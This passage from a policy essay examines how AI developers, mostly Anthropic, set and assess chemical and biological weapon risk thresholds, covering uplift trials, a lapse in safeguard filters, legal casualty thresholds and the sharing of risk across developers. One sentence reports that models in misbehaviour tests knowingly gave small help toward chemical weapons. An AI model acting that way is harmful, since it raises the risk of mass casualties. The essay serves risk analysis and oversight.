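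Anthropic has also published rough probabilities, though only for new weapons developed by well-resourced teams. According to Mowshowitz, the August report gives each potential developer a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these gives a probability of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each potential developer. The report's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which would correspond to ten potential developers.

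Mowshowitz thinks several of these inputs are too low. He points out that Anthropic itself believes secret weapons programmes exist, which makes a 1 to 10 per cent chance of an attempt hard to defend. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for determining the size of the risk. Nobody has published an equivalent calculation for a novice with a known chemical weapon.

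### The threshold for known weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns existing types of weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly."

A model that reaches the threshold can still be released. Anthropic commits to keeping stronger safeguards on such models, including filters that block dangerous answers. It also recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The threshold therefore depends on what a model can do, while the recommended argument addresses how likely harm is once the safeguards are in place.

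Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although no single test result had put its models over the threshold. It called the decision precautionary, because the model's results had improved too much to rule out the danger. The main result, given in the February report, came from a two-day trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 25 per cent to participants with only the internet and 63 per cent to those who also had Opus 4. The second score was 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. A score of 70 per cent would have met the threshold, and that is well within the reported margin of 13 points either way.

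Every participant also made errors that would have caused the plan to fail. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, which is sensible if a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary filter. By February 2026, it judged that its protected models "potentially" met the threshold. Later that year, according to gentic.news, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold.

After that first decision, Anthropic stopped repeating the trial for its best models. It reserves these expensive studies for weaker models whose classification is in doubt, so the February report describes Claude Opus 4.6 partly with results from Opus 4. This evidence is enough to decide which safeguards a model needs, but it does not show how much more a newer model helps novices than the last one did, which an estimate of expected harm requires.

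In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its higher threshold, for novel weapons, to track the threat more closely. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce world-class experts, but the weapon's effects need only be comparable to those of COVID-19.

The new threshold therefore requires a larger contribution from AI but less damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but says they do not meet the new threshold. Neither version of the threshold matters much for chemical weapons, which are unlikely to cause as much damage as either requires.

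### Who has tested the chemistry?

Although the threshold covers chemical weapons, Anthropic's published evidence for it is almost entirely biological. The February report summarises five kinds of evidence on "chemical and biological" capabilities:

- the planning trial
- conversations with biosecurity specialists
- long virology tasks
- virology questions with images
- general tests of laboratory biology

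The programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses in the filters uses eight biological questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also focuses more on biology, with less than a page on chemical risks and ten sets of results on biological ones.

More recently, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, used feedback from three chemists on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Three opinions can reveal an obvious danger, but they cannot measure a change of a few percentage points. The biosecurity group SecureBio has reported on one of Anthropic's risk reports, but the company disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risk for Mythos 5.1. Outsiders did test the model for other dangers.

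Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer in some tests, knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". This result came from a study of whether models would misbehave. It is evidence about the models' willingness to help, which affects how often safeguards work, but it does not show whether the help would have made an attack more likely to succeed.

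There is even less information about real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Anthropic may have found no chemical cases, or none that seemed to warrant a category. In OpenAI's experience in 2025, most of several hundred worrying queries were about poisons, which suggests that there is interest in chemical misuse.

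Other companies set similar thresholds but assess chemistry differently. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that give novices meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since July 2025, at first as a precaution.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to using the language of expected harm. A model reaches the framework's threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In principle, this could cover a small rise in the probability of a very bad attack, but the framework gives no figure for "severe", so it is impossible to work out how small a rise would count.

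Under Amazon's framework of February 2025, a model crosses the threshold only if it meets three conditions. The model must give expert-level instruction, the instruction must provide material uplift over public tools, and a non-expert must then be able to produce and use a weapon reliably. In chemistry, the model that Gupta and colleagues tested easily met the first condition but did not meet the second.

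| Developer | Who the threshold is about | How it assesses chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Mostly from biology, with a small expert review in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | From biology |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | As part of one category for all four CBRN weapons |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | In a separate trial with 137 chemistry novices |

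Gupta and colleagues' results are a good reason to test each field separately, since a company that tested only biology would have missed the uplift in radiological planning. A model's biological ability may still give a rough warning of its chemical ability, because a model that is good at one science is usually good at others. But it is a much less reliable guide to chemical uplift, since the search results, practical obstacles and likely mistakes differ between the two fields.

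### Why Anthropic's August rating was higher

In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, but not as low as before. The company had raised its published rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low", mainly because of a gap in the safeguards rather than a new test of what the models could do.

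The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because the same fault stopped the company from logging this traffic for review.

Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

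The gap probably added very little risk. In the invented chemical model, 0.05 people per million attempt an attack each year. At that rate, the chance that any of the 50,000 contractors would have tried during those eleven months was about 1 in 440. The chance would be higher if someone had taken the job to get access, but it is hard to justify a higher rating from this incident alone.

Anthropic's stronger reason was that the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown gaps existed. In the expected-harm formula, safeguards reduce the probability that a would-be attacker gets useful help. Suppose that AI without safeguards would add 1.2 casualties a year, as in the chemical model when the number of attackers stays the same. If safeguards are estimated to prevent 95 per cent of these casualties, 0.06 a year remain. Lowering that estimate to 80 per cent quadruples the remaining casualties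 to 0.24 a year, even if the model is no more capable.

Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating to "low" because the earlier assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. By its corrected assessment, the risk did not rise between the two reports. The February estimate had the kind of flaw Ord and colleagues warn about, in which an argument looks sound but leaves something out.

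Mowshowitz notes that the ratings have no strict definitions, so the conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey". A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimate doubled or that it rose tenfold, and an assessor would need to know which before using it in a calculation.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review, which could examine these judgements. It did not request one for the August report.

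### What the laws count

California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer's model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The bill's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage each apply to a single incident, and only property damage counts towards the $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act uses the same casualty threshold.

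The law's threshold applies to a "single incident", so it doesn't add up harm across separate chemical attacks. Ten attacks that each killed or seriously injured 40 people would harm 400 people without meeting the threshold, while one attack that killed or seriously injured 51 would meet it. An expected-harm calculation would count the ten attacks as almost eight times as harmful. The repeated smaller attacks in Anthropic's argument would therefore meet the threshold only if at least one of them were large enough by itself.

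The $1 billion threshold also counts only property damage. In the earlier example, most of the $5 billion loss came from fear, lost business and political reaction. A poison that dispersed without ruining buildings could cost society billions but cause well under $1 billion in property damage. Whether the attack met the threshold would then depend on the number of casualties.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk that their most advanced models will make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier or more damaging. The code has no casualty threshold, and each company sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk. This avoids the odd results that a fixed number can produce, but two companies could reach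 opposite conclusions about the same chemical risk and both comply.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would leave chemical risk out of the testing requirements. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks lawmakers to make large developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI, and automated research. Anthropic chose these because the harm is severe and hard to reverse, and AI could plausibly enable it soon. It expects the list to change.

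The proposal also defines catastrophic risk much as California does. Developers would have to report any harm from such a risk within 15 days of discovering the harm. A company would therefore have to report a chemical attack that its model had materially helped to cause, but would not have had to test for the danger beforehand.

Anthropic's omission of chemical risk follows from its ranking, but the ranking only partly justifies it. If testing budgets are limited, biology should get most of the money. Chemistry can still deserve a small share, because researchers usually learn more from the first good measurement of a neglected risk than from another measurement of a familiar one. The omission could also weaken existing law. Anthropic wants Congress not to override state laws unless it passes a rigorous federal system, and even then would let federal rules replace state ones only for specific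 functions such as catastrophic-risk testing. If Congress did that with Anthropic's four categories, federal rules could replace California's requirements on chemical risk.

### Small changes on either side of a threshold

A threshold turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose expected harm without AI is 9 casualties a year, as in the four-step example, and a company adds strong safeguards to any model that makes an attacker at least 2.8 times as likely to succeed. Suppose also that the safeguards remove 95 per cent of the added harm. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 applied to scores for written plans, not probabilities of success.

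| Chance of success with AI | Casualties AI adds without safeguards | Strong safeguards? | Casualties AI adds in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 6.3 | No | 6.3 |
| 2.7 times | 15.3 | No | 15.3 |
| 2.8 times | 16.2 | Yes | 0.8 |

The model just below the threshold is the most dangerous, adding about 19 times as much harm as the slightly more capable model just above it. A company could reduce this effect by lowering the threshold or adding safeguards in stages, but doing so would block more legitimate users.

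In February 2026, the models below the threshold included Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic described as a major commercial model. It had only the company's baseline protections, such as training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic argues that such models contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. That may well be true of pandemics, but the company has published too little evidence to tell whether it is true of a chemical attack with a hundred casualties.

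gentic.news argues that gaps in the evidence make companies more likely to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, because they usually need positive evidence to declare that it has. It proposes intermediate warning levels, at which uncertainty would count in favour of caution. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 shows that a company can already treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Anthropic also added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5, while concluding that the model had not reached the threshold for such weapons.

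Mowshowitz thinks a leading developer would act if a model were obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and would change the threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless. He objects to changing thresholds in this way because companies adopted them to bind themselves before the pressure to release a product could affect their judgement. Neither practice helps much with small chemical risks, because those risks are not obvious.

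### When every developer adds a little

Anthropic reports both marginal and absolute risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and safeguards. In February, it rated both "very low but not negligible".

Several companies' models can together add risk even if no single model adds any marginal risk. Suppose three companies offer equally good models, and using any one of them raises the feasibility of an attack from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, which raises expected harm from 9 to 12 casualties a year. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and expected harm would stay at 12. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, although the three together add 3 expected casualties a year.

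One way to divide the responsibility is to average the harm each model adds over every order in which the models could have appeared. The first model would have added 3 casualties a year and the other two none. Each model comes first in a third of the orders, so each company's share is 1 casualty a year, and the shares add up to the true total. Economists call this share the Shapley value. It suits questions of responsibility, but it does not predict the effect of one company acting alone, which would still be zero.

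Anthropic's absolute measure would reveal the problem in this example because it covers all the models together. Its weakness is that it assumes other companies have equally good safeguards. If all three companies blocked 95 per cent of the added harm, their models would together add 0.15 casualties a year. If one company had no safeguards, attackers could switch to its model and the total would return to 3. Anthropic's absolute measure would still give 0.15, and Anthropic's marginal risk would be close to zero. Both figures would be correct as defined, but the actual harm from AI would be 20 times the higher figure.

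A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021, reveals contributions that build up over time but not who made them. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic similarly promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety case.
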